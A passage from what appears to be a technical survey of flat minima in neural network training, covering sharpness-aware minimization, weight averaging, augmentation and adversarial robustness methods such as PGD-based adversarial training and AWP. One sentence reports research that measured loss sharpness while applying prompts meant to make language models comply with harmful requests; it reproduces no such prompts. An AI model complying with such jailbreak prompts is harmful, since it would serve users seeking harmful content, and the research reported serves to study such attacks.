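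This is some of the best evidence that flatness causes lower test error, because sharpness and test error fall together within a few epochs from the same starting weights. But SAM can also change the network's hidden activations and how its outputs respond to changes in the weights, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from flatness. The practical benefit is clearer, and using SAM for 5 of 200 epochs adds only about 2.5% to the training compute.

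### Depth, weak features and privacy

In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) found another effect of SAM that does not depend on reaching a flat minimum. They trained diagonal linear networks, in which each feature's coefficient is the product of one weight per layer, using logistic loss on separable data. On such data the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the weights keep growing. With one layer, the weights end up pointing in the same direction under SAM as under gradient descent, but with two or more layers the two methods can behave very differently.

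Suppose a two-layer network is trained on a single example with a weak feature of size 1 and a strong one of size 2. Under gradient descent, the network comes to rely on the strong feature. Moon and colleagues first analyzed a version of SAM that perturbs every weight by the same amount ρ. If a feature of size μ has the same positive weight w in both layers, its weights change at a rate of μ(w − ρ) in rescaled time, so they grow if they start above ρ and shrink if they start below it. With ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.2 for the weak feature and 0.8 for the strong one, the network ends up relying only on the weak feature.

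They proved that if a two-layer model is trained with standard SAM and the loss goes to zero, the final direction is the same as for gradient descent. But SAM may rely on weak features early on and shift to strong ones later, which they trace to the division by ‖g‖ in ε. Real training stops after a finite time, so this order can affect the finished network. The proofs cover very simple models, although experiments on real data agreed with them.

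A preference for weak features could also harm privacy. Moon and colleagues connect their result to a study of SAM and membership privacy by Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that SAM captures atypical patterns better than gradient descent. Membership privacy concerns whether someone can tell from a model that a particular example was in its training data. Patterns shared by only a few examples are the most likely to reveal this, so learning them may increase leakage. Lower sharpness therefore isn't a reliable sign that a model has memorized less about individuals.

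### Lower curvature but higher language-modeling loss

SAM often helps when fine-tuning language models, but it does worse at training them from scratch. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained transformers to predict the next token in web text, using either SAM or AdamW, the version of Adam usually used for language models. For models of 24, 43 and 118 million weights, SAM had a slightly higher loss on held-out text than AdamW after the same number of steps, even though it used twice the computation. At 1.2 billion weights, training with SAM broke down numerically unless ρ started small, and then SAM only matched AdamW.

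The next table gives results for the 24-million-weight model, trained on an amount of text proportional to its size.

| Method | Held-out loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| SAM with Adam's scaling | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM with Adam's scaling | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM had the smallest top eigenvalue and the highest loss. Singh and colleagues report that repeat runs differed only in about the fourth decimal place, so random variation does not explain these differences.

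They explain this with the two parts of the Hessian, one based on the Jacobian and the other on the remaining error. The first also depends on the predicted probabilities, so SAM can shrink it by increasing the model's confidence, whether or not the model is right. With two possible answers, this part is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. In image classifiers, both parts contributed about equally to SAM's push toward lower sharpness. In language models, the first part dominated, and the two usually opposed each other.

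Their solution, Functional-SAM, computes the Jacobian at the perturbed weights but keeps the prediction error from the original weights. Baek and colleagues had isolated the same change in their experiments on label noise, using a separate perturbation for each example. Singh and colleagues also scaled the perturbation with the statistics that Adam uses to scale its steps. The combination beat AdamW at every model size. For the largest model, it reached 3.05 after 10,000 steps, compared with 3.08 for AdamW.

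This success gives little reason to train language models this way, because each step takes twice as much computation as an AdamW step. For the 118-million-weight model, Functional-SAM improved the loss from 3.28 to 3.25 over 10,000 steps. In the paper's other set of runs, AdamW trained a model of that size on roughly twice as much text and reached 3.12. The two sets of runs are not a controlled comparison, but it seems better to use extra computation to train on more text when more is available. The models never saw the same batch twice, so they had little opportunity to memorize. The improvement may therefore have more to do with faster learning than with a smaller gap between training and test performance.

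### What a successful method says about its theory

SAM's success gives the flatness theory some support, because the theory led Foret and colleagues to a method that worked. But SAM changes several things at once, and any of them could be responsible. A stricter test is whether following the theory more closely improves SAM, and often it doesn't. Including the derivative term that SAM omits made results worse, and using a single perturbation for the whole training set, as in the original bound, lost most of the benefit. Wen, Ma and Li concluded that each of the two approximations behind SAM is misleading on its own, and that together they give the right effect for full-batch gradients only by accident.

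The late-switching experiments suggest that flatness may still contribute to SAM's gains. *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* calls the relationship between wide minima and performance on new data its most important open problem. SAM is worth trying for someone training an image classifier over many epochs, perhaps only near the end of training, with ρ chosen by validation accuracy instead of sharpness. Its record on image benchmarks is not a good reason to expect the same gains from every method that lowers curvature, or to assume that SAM will also protect against adversarial inputs or forgetting.

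## Weight averaging and distribution shift

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that SGD passes through late in training. Like SAM, it finds flatter solutions than ordinary training, but it needs only one gradient per step instead of two. Averaging has worked particularly well under distribution shift, though researchers disagree about whether flatness is the reason.

### Averaging along one training run

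Izmailov and colleagues usually begin SWA after about 75% of a network's normal training. Training then continues with a learning rate that either stays fairly high or repeatedly falls and jumps back up. After each epoch, or at the low point of each cycle, the algorithm adds the current weights to a running average in which every saved network counts equally. If the network uses batch normalization, a final pass over the data recomputes the normalization statistics for the averaged weights.

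On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a VGG network from 72.55% to 73.91% and that of a 164-layer residual network from 78.49% to 79.77%, with no extra epochs. On ImageNet, ten further epochs with SWA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97%, though the baseline was not trained for those ten epochs. The averaged network can be far more accurate than the networks that go into it. In a CIFAR-100 run with a constant learning rate, single networks stayed at about 65% accuracy, and the network with their averaged weights reached 81.7%.

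Izmailov and colleagues explain this by the geometry of high dimensions. If each of a million weights fluctuates independently around a central value with a standard deviation of 0.001, the network is almost always about 1 away from the center. The average of 25 such networks is only about 0.2 away. They argue that the center of a wide low region is safer than its edge because the test loss surface is shifted relative to the training loss surface. The loss did rise more slowly in random directions around the SWA solution than around the SGD one. SWA often had a slightly higher training loss, so its lower test error did not come from a better fit to the training data.

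Their paper also contains the rival explanation, which is that averaging the weights of nearby networks gives almost the same result as ensembling. Ensembling is a standard way to reduce errors by averaging the outputs of several networks. For x = 1, two copies of the two-weight network with weights (1.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 1.1) output 1.08 and 0.88, which average 0.98. A network with their averaged weights, (1, 1), outputs 1. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, successive networks chose the same label for at most 87% of test images, while the weight average and the ensemble agreed on 95%.

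### The gentle side of the valley

He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, argued that "flat" and "sharp" are too crude to describe the solutions SWA finds. Along many directions, the loss rises steeply on one side of a solution and slowly on the other. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the slope along one such direction was at least 15 times greater on the steep side at distances between 0.6 and 2 from the solution.

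Suppose the training loss rises by 1 per unit to the right of its minimum and by 10 per unit to the left, and new data shift this curve by one unit in either direction with equal probability. At the training minimum, the test loss is 10 or 1, an average of 5.5. One unit to the right, the test loss is 0 or 2, an average of 1, although the training loss is higher there. Haowei He and colleagues prove a general version of this result for random shifts in many dimensions.

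Averaging the weights helps because SGD spends more time where the slope is gentle, which pulls the average toward that side. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step from −0.05 lands at 0.95, and ten small steps then lead back to −0.05. The average position over this cycle is 0.45, where the expected test loss is about 3.5. The curvature is zero on both sides of the minimum in this example, so the better point cannot be identified from the Hessian. He and colleagues also show that two solutions in the same valley can appear to differ in width only because one lies farther from the steep side.

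To test the theory, they ran SGD from SWA solutions with a small learning rate to move toward the bottom of the same valley. For the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, training accuracy rose from 97.48% to 99.12%, but test accuracy fell from 80.69% to 76.56%. For a 110-layer network, test accuracy fell by only 0.65 points. Izmailov and colleagues had reached 78.49% with ordinary training of the 164-layer network, so the larger drop overstates SWA's practical advantage. The drop is good evidence that the point with the lowest training loss need not be the best one, but the further training could also have caused overfitting unrelated to asymmetry.

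### SWAD and unseen domains

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) applied weight averaging to domain generalization, in which a model trains on several kinds of data and is tested on a new kind. The PACS data set contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, so a model might train on the first three and be tested on sketches. Cha and colleagues reasoned that the training and test loss surfaces differ more under such a shift, so flatness should matter more.

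Their theorem limits the loss on the new domain to the sum of three terms. The first is the worst training loss within a radius γ of the weights, which is low at a flat minimum. The second measures how far the new domain's images differ from those of the training domains, using the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains assign to any set of images. The third is a statistical confidence term. For photographs and sketches, the second term is close to 1, because almost every image clearly belongs to one or the other. The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing in this case. It also assumes that the correct label for an image is the same in every domain.

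The method, SWAD, averages the weights after every step instead of every epoch. Averaging starts when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops falling, and ends when that loss stays well above its level at the start of averaging (30% above on most data sets). Both changes suit domain generalization, where training is short and networks can overfit within a few epochs.

On DomainBed, a benchmark with five data sets and a common protocol, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with a published 63.3% for ordinary training. Part of this gap comes from longer training. Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on the largest data set, which by itself raised the accuracy of ordinary training there from 40.9% to 44.0%. When they reran ordinary training, it averaged 64.2%, 2.7 points below SWAD. Plain SWA scored 65.6%.

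*SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima* also tested whether SWAD was simply a better classifier on familiar domains. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy on familiar domains from 96.6% to 97.6%, about as much as SWAD did. But on unseen domains CutMix lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%, while SWAD raised it to 87.1%. The results for SAM are harder to reconcile with the paper's theory, because SAM raised accuracy on familiar domains to 97.4% but made no significant difference on unseen ones.

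### The case for diversity

In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) concluded that flatness does not explain these gains. They pointed out that the flatness term in Cha and colleagues' bound does not interact with the term for the shift, so flatness should help equally whether the shift is large, small or absent. They also compared averaging with SAM on OfficeHome, a data set of everyday objects, with artistic images as the unseen domain. SAM's solutions were about as flat as the averaged ones, measured by the Hessian trace, but less accurate. Combining the two methods gave even flatter solutions but did not improve accuracy over averaging alone.

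Their alternative starts from the expected squared error of a single model, which is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. The bias is the difference between the correct answer and the average answer of all the models that training might produce. The variance measures how much those models disagree. For an average of M models, the error is approximately

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M,

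where the covariance measures how far the models' deviations from their average answer coincide.

Suppose the correct output for some input is 1, and the models' outputs average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.09, so a single model has an expected squared error of 0.13. The table shows the effect of averaging 20 models.

| Models averaged | Covariance | Expected squared error |
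|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.09 | 0.04 + 0.0045 + 0.0855 = 0.13 |
| Partly different | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.0045 + 0.0285 = 0.073 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.04 + 0.0045 = 0.0445 |

The weights must also lie close enough together for their average to behave like an ensemble. The two-weight network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but halfway between them it always outputs zero. Ramé and colleagues therefore fine-tune all their models from the same pretrained network, with only moderately different settings.

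Averaging can help more under distribution shift because models that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on unfamiliar ones. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 on familiar inputs, averaging the partly different models would reduce the error there by about 0.006, compared with 0.057 under the shift. Ramé and colleagues prove for a simplified model of wide networks that variance grows as test inputs move away from the training inputs. Averaging does little if the correct answers change. If the correct answer in the example became 0, the squared bias would be 0.64, and averaging would only lower the error from 0.73 to about 0.67. Consistent with this, averaging failed on a version of MNIST in which the link between color and label reverses at test time.

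Their method, DiWA, averages the weights of networks from separate training runs, because these networks are more diverse than those from a single run. The next table gives the average accuracies they report on DomainBed. For the last column, they trained the final layer by itself before the rest of the network.

| Method | Random final layer | Final layer trained first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.6% | 65.6% |
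| Weight average along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Ramé and colleagues report that DiWA scores 68.0%, 1.1 points above SWAD's 66.9%, but SWAD started from a random final layer. With the same initialization, DiWA leads by only 0.2 points and needs 60 runs to do so. Averaging checkpoints from one run improves on ordinary training by 1.5 to 2.0 points, and using separate runs adds another 0.2 to 0.9. Diversity between runs is therefore not the main source of the gain, although the variance argument may still apply to checkpoints from one run, since they also differ from each other.

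The results with SAM are stronger evidence against the flatness explanation. Adding SAM to the DiWA runs lowered accuracy on the artistic images from 67.3% to 66.7% with 20 models, and from 67.7% to 67.4% with 60. Cha and colleagues had already found that SWAD's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 65.5% when they added SAM, although they did not retune SAM for the combination. They suggested that SAM makes the averaged weights less diverse, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed that checkpoints from a SAM run make more similar predictions. Neither account neatly explains why weight averages were slightly but consistently more accurate than ensembles of the same models, and the approximation does not predict this difference.

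Averaging can help even when the curvature is fixed. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), which averages checkpoints from an intermediate stage of language-model training, analyzes them in a quadratic bowl with a fixed Hessian. If checkpoints scatter around the bottom with standard deviation s along a direction of curvature λ, their mean excess loss is ½λs². Averaging the weights of ten independent checkpoints cuts this to a tenth. For s = 0.1, that lowers the loss by 0.45 if λ is 100 but only 0.0045 if λ is 1, so averaging helps most in sharp directions.

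The practical case for averaging holds whether or not flatness explains the gains. Both groups improved on their own baselines by about two points or more, and averaging along one run adds almost no computation. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) still describes the flatness account as the "common intuition" behind averaging. Flatness may contribute, but variance reduction better explains why averaging outperforms SAM on new domains.

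### Data augmentation as a route to flatness

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) uses flatness to explain why training on altered images makes networks more robust. Yoo and Yoon assume that the alterations can produce every image within some small distance of the original. A small change to the weights affects the output for each image in the same way as some small change to that image would. If a network has zero loss on all the nearby images, its loss therefore stays at zero under small weight changes, so the minimum is flat. They then use Cha and colleagues' bound to link flatness to robustness under distribution shift.

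They tested five kinds of augmentation. All columns except the last are for CIFAR-100. The worst-case measure is the one Keskar and colleagues used.

| Augmentation | Altered images within 0.05 of the original | PAC-Bayes sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Error on corrupted images | Accuracy on unseen PACS domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 179.92 | 8.98 | 59.05% | 79.8% |
| AugMix | 1.07% | 155.74 | 8.35 | 42.64% | 82.1% |
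| RandAugment | 0.60% | 151.15 | 7.95 | 46.59% | 83.4% |
| PixMix | 0.11% | 136.07 | 8.00 | 35.14% | 79.5% |
| DeepAug | 0% | 71.56 | 13.49 | 62.34% | 64.4% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 135.48 | 42.82 | 70.92% | 83.7% |

The three methods that produce nearby images gave flatter networks and fewer errors on corrupted images. On ImageNet, where DeepAug does produce relatively close images, it had the lowest error on corrupted images, which further supports the link. But Yoo and Yoon's results do not fit their claim that denser coverage brings larger gains. PixMix covers the neighborhood much more thinly than AugMix, yet it had a lower error on all six corruption benchmarks. On PACS, StyleAug did best without producing any nearby images. DeepAug's networks were by far the flattest on one measure but sharper than ordinarily trained networks on another. On OfficeHome, only AugMix helped, by 0.3 points.

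The experiments also cannot show that flatness causes the robustness. Augmentation trains a network directly on altered images, so it could produce both flatness and robustness without one leading to the other. In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, augmented networks were often more robust despite being sharper. Yoo and Yoon's theory does not cover methods that alter labels as well as images, such as mixup, and they acknowledge testing a limited range of augmentations and benchmarks.

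### Newer tests of flatness-seeking methods

Several recent studies report that SAM and its variants help under shift. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) compared eight versions of SAM and found that the original improved performance on new distributions and the strongest variants improved it further. *VASSO* (2025) describes a variant with less noisy perturbations, which had a higher average accuracy than its competitors on four DomainBed data sets. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) found that SAM did much better than SGD on shifted data, but ensembling also worked well. These results make SAM more promising than Cha and colleagues' PACS experiment suggested, but they don't show that flatness caused the improvement, and among fine-tuned CLIP models,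 the flatter ones did worse under shift.

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, give a reason why flatness alone can fail. They consider K training domains drawn at random from a larger population of domains. With a single weight, the expected excess loss on that population is approximately

v/(2Kλ) + ½σ²λ,

where λ is the average curvature, v is the variance of the slope between domains, and σ is the size of random fluctuations in the weight. Flatness reduces the second term but increases the first. With four domains, v = 0.04 and σ = 0.1, both terms are 0.005 at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 0.01, the second nearly vanishes, but the first rises to 0.5. The reason is that each domain tilts the loss surface, which does the most harm in flat directions, as in the first section's example.

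The training method SAGE combines a modified SAM perturbation with extra noise when the domains' gradients disagree, and it set a new best result on DomainBed. SAGE uses rough substitutes for both terms in the formula, so its success does not directly confirm the formula. The formula is also most accurate when K, the number of training domains, is large, whereas DomainBed models train on only three to five.

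## Flatness and adversarial examples

Unlike distribution shift, an adversarial attack targets a model's weaknesses by looking for the input change that does the most damage. Ordinary training gives almost no protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained a ResNet-18 that classified 94.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When an attacker could change every color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the model's accuracy fell to 0.0%. Researchers have tried to fix this by flattening three different surfaces, with very different results.

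### Training against an attacker

The standard defense is adversarial training, which solves a min–max problem:

minimize over w: the average over training examples of max L(w, x + δ, y), over all δ with no entry larger than ε.

Here x is an image, y its label and δ the attacker's change. The limit ε is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10, on a color scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every color value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and reduces any change larger than ε to ε. Training typically repeats this ten times per batch, then updates the weights using the altered images. In the comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 43.7%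 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.4%.

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), one network's error on attacked test images rose from 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate to 51.4% at the end of training, while its loss on attacked training images fell the whole time. This rise in test error is called robust overfitting. In an example from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), a network ended training with 84% accuracy on attacked training images and 43% on attacked test images.

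### Three loss surfaces

The word "flat" can refer to any of three surfaces here.

| Surface | What varies | Method that flattens it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss over weights | The weights, with unaltered images | SAM |
| Adversarial loss over weights | The weights, with a new attack computed at each setting | Adversarial weight perturbation |
| Loss over inputs | The image, with fixed weights | Adversarial training, curvature regularization |

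The two-weight network, whose output is w₁w₂x, shows how the ordinary loss over weights, the adversarial loss over weights and the loss over inputs differ. Suppose an attacker can move its training input, x = 1, by up to 0.1. At the weights (1, 1), the ordinary loss is 0 and the adversarial loss is 0.005. Raising w₁ by 1% raises the ordinary loss by 0.00005 and the adversarial loss by about 0.00116, 23 times as much. Rescaling the weights to (10, 0.1) makes the ordinary loss over weights 50 times sharper but leaves the loss over inputs unchanged.

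Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, warn against expecting flatness of the ordinary loss to track adversarial robustness. Wu and colleagues note that earlier researchers measured the adversarial loss at different weights by attacking the original network once and reusing those images. An attack designed for one network may fail on another, so this method made the loss surface look too flat, and the researchers did not find the link to robustness they expected.

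### Perturbing inputs and weights together

With fresh attacks at every weight setting, Wu and colleagues found that the adversarial loss surface was flat until about the point of best test robustness and grew sharper as robust overfitting set in. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), tries to keep it flat. For each batch, it:

1. computes attacked images with ten PGD steps;
2. moves the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss on those images, by up to 0.5% or 1% of the size of each layer's weights;
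3. computes the gradient at the moved weights, then applies it to the original weights.

AWP is essentially SAM applied to the adversarial loss. SAM doubles the time ordinary training takes, but AWP adds only about 8% to adversarial training, because the ten PGD steps already take up most of the training time.

The table shows accuracy on attacked test images for a small residual network with ε = 8/255. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training.

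| Data | Adversarial training, best | Adversarial training, end | With AWP, best | With AWP, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP gained 10.3 points at the end of training but only 2.6 over a network stopped when it performed best, so early stopping alone provides most of the benefit. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, also concluded that AWP works mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. They found that small weight perturbations improved the best robustness somewhat, while large ones clearly reduced it. They suggested that resisting large weight changes uses up capacity the network needs to resist attacks on its inputs.

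### Does flatness cause the robustness?

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness for many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in adversarial loss under random changes of up to half the size of each layer's weights. Their worst-case measure is the rise under the most harmful change they could find within a limit of only 0.075%. Across all their models, average-case flatness correlated with adversarial loss on test images at 0.85, and worst-case flatness at 0.54. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was not correlated with robustness.

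The next table gives some of their results. Lower numbers are better in the error columns and mean a flatter loss landscape in the last two, which describe the networks at the end of training.

| Method | Error under attack, end of training | Error under attack, stopped early | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabeled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 53.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
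| AWP | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Mish activation | 59.8% | 53.7% | 1.56 | 3.54 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 53.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

The flatter networks mostly had lower error at the end of training, but this pattern largely disappears with early stopping. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network by the average-case measure, but did 2.3 points worse than plain adversarial training when stopped early. Weight averaging and the Mish activation function produced networks that were slightly sharper than the baseline on average, yet both did a little better than the baseline when stopped early. These error rates come from 1,000 test images, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Still, flatness at the end of training seems to be a much better indicator of how far a network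 has overfitted than of how robust the method can be at its best.

Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping leads to flatter minima, which is consistent with flatness improving robustness. But overfitting could also cause both sharpness and high adversarial loss. Their networks' adversarial loss on test images reached about 4, well above the 2.3 from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. A loss that high means the network is confidently wrong, and confidence can make the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights.

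The clearest evidence that a flatter loss surface does not always make a network more robust comes from Wu and colleagues' own experiments. Random weight perturbations as large as the weights themselves produced a surface about as flat as AWP's but made the network less robust. Raising AWP's perturbation from 0.5% to 2% gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but lowered robustness on both training and test images. In both cases, the large perturbations made the network harder to train, so its robustness fell even on the training images. Flattening the adversarial loss can narrow the gap, but this improves test robustness only as long as training robustness stays high.

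### SAM without adversarial training

AWP flattens the loss on adversarial examples. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) tested whether flattening the loss on ordinary examples is enough to improve robustness. They trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with ten-step PGD.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with ε = 1/255 | Attack with ε = 2/255 |
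|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 90.9% | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| Adversarial, total length of change at most 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |

SAM added 16.5 points against the weaker attack and 6.7 against the stronger one. Both attacks used perturbations far smaller than the usual 8/255, and SAM's protection was mostly gone at 2/255.

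Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to the link between a layer's inputs and its weights. Adversarial training perturbs the inputs and SAM perturbs the weights, so both push the network away from features that small changes can flip. In their simplified model, one feature is reliable under attack and many others have an average strength of η. Adversarial training with perturbations of size ε multiplies the weight on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), which doubles the weight when η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. According to their formula, a SAM perturbation of the same size raises the weight by less than 0.2%.

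They recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when a user cannot accept lower accuracy on unaltered images or much more computation. The computational argument is sound, since ten-step adversarial training takes several times as much computation as SAM. The accuracy argument is weak for CIFAR-10, where the mild adversarial training in the last row of the table is only 0.1 points less accurate than standard training on unaltered images and about four times as accurate as SAM under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, the same mild training does reduce accuracy on unaltered images, to 74.8%, compared with 76.9% for standard training and 78.7% for SAM.

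### Adversarial examples in flat regions

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured sharpness at each step of a PGD attack, using the upper bound on relative flatness that Han and colleagues later used as a penalty. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing. The attacked images ended up in a very flat region where the network still misclassified them. This happened with four architectures.

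The reason lies in the formula for the bound, whose last factor, 1 − ‖p‖², depends only on the predicted probabilities p. With two classes, that factor is 0.02 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, rises to 0.5 at the decision boundary, and returns to 0.02 when the correct class has a probability of 0.01. Because the correct label does not appear in the formula, low sharpness at an input shows that the network is confident, but not that it is right.

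Adversarial training moved these flat regions farther from the original images but did not remove them. In networks trained with ε above 5/255, attacks limited to 12/255 left images in sharp regions, but a 50-step attack limited to 24/255 still reached flat ones. Because 24/255 is three times the usual limit, this result is weak evidence about ordinary attacks. Walter and colleagues also tried prompts designed to make three language models comply with harmful requests. Sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna, while for Llama 2 it stayed fairly high on average.

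The same group also tried to turn flatness into a guarantee, most fully in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the layers before the last one can stretch any change in the input by a factor of at most L, and the feature vector has a length of at least r. An input change of length δ then changes the features by at most a fraction Lδ/r of their length. A change of the same relative size in the last layer's weights would have the same effect on the output. The Taylor expansion over the weights then limits the rise in loss to

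δ²L²κ/(2r²) + a term proportional to δ³,

where κ is the upper bound on relative flatness. Choosing the largest acceptable rise and solving for δ gives a safe distance. Leaving out the cubic term, κ = 2, r = 1 and δ = 0.1 give a limit of 0.01 if L is 1, but a limit of 1 if L is 10. A flat last layer is thus little help if the earlier layers amplify small changes. The derivation also drops the gradient of each example's loss, which is why Opazo could refute the guarantee.

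In the 2025 paper, Walter and colleagues showed the limits of flatness more directly. They multiplied a trained network's last-layer weights by up to 50, which made the network more confident and its loss flatter. Along the path of a weak attack, the loss then stayed almost constant for longer before rising sharply.

Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by a score of 2, and an attack reduces this lead to 1 and then to −0.5.

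| Lead of the correct class | Loss with s = 1 | Loss with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 5.0 |

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so exactly the same images fool both networks, even though the loss looks much safer with s = 10 until the prediction flips. This kind of flattening therefore does not make the predicted label any more robust. Walter and colleagues count the wider flat region as local robustness because they define robustness by the rise in loss, but they acknowledge that it is too small to prevent wrong labels.

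### Flattening the loss over inputs

The loss over inputs is most directly connected to adversarial examples. Suppose an image's loss must rise by 1 before the network misclassifies it, and the slope in the attacker's direction is 1. If the loss rises in a straight line, the attacker has to move the image a distance of 1. With a curvature of 10, the distance falls to 0.36, and with a curvature of 100, to 0.13. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a few epochs of training on attacked images greatly reduced this curvature, and asked whether the reduction caused the robustness or was a by-product.

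To find out, they reduced the curvature without training on attacked images. Their method, CURE, computes the gradient at an image and at a nearby point in a direction where curvature tends to be high, and penalizes the squared difference. The ResNet-18's accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a larger network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Calling the first result "comparable" to adversarial training is generous, but the experiment is still much stronger causal evidence than any of the results on flatness over weights.

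In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) penalized the largest gap between the true loss and its linear approximation within the attack limit. They also penalized the change in loss that this approximation predicts, because a perfectly linear loss can still be steep. On ImageNet, training with their method was five times faster than adversarial training, and the resulting model reached 47% accuracy against attacks of up to 4/255.

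Both groups had to deal with the possibility that a defense makes the test attack fail without making the network more robust. PGD follows the gradient, so it can miss nearby adversarial examples when the gradient is misleading, as it can be on a jagged loss surface. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training with only one or two PGD steps made the loss extremely nonlinear around the training images, so that weak attacks failed but strong ones still succeeded.

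A very flat surface can also make the test misleading. In the example with a lead of 2, the slope of the loss with respect to the lead is 0.12 when s is 1. When s is 50, the slope is about 10⁻⁴², which a computer may round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

The strength of the attack can change which method looks best. In one of Qin and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR-10, adversarial training scored 57.9% against a weak attack, and their own method scored 56.4%. Against their strongest attack, adversarial training fell to 49.8%, while their method fell only to 52.8%. Wei and colleagues tested SAM only against ten-step PGD, so some of its apparent gain could also disappear under a stronger attack.

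Wu and colleagues tested AWP with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. AWP raised the accuracy under these attacks of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that keeps predictions on clean and attacked images close together, from 53.1% to 56.2%. RST, which also trains on extra unlabeled images and was the strongest method without AWP, gained less, rising from 59.5% to 60.1%. We would expect this smaller gain if AWP mainly prevents overfitting, since more data also does that, but a network pretrained on other images still gained 2.5 points.

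These results put AWP at the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020, both with and without extra data. That ranking is too old to show whether the leading defenses of 2026 use weight perturbation. In 2025, Walter and colleagues still described neural networks as "notoriously brittle" under attack and judged that optimizing for flatness had helped but had not produced strong robustness.

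## Language models under fine-tuning and quantization

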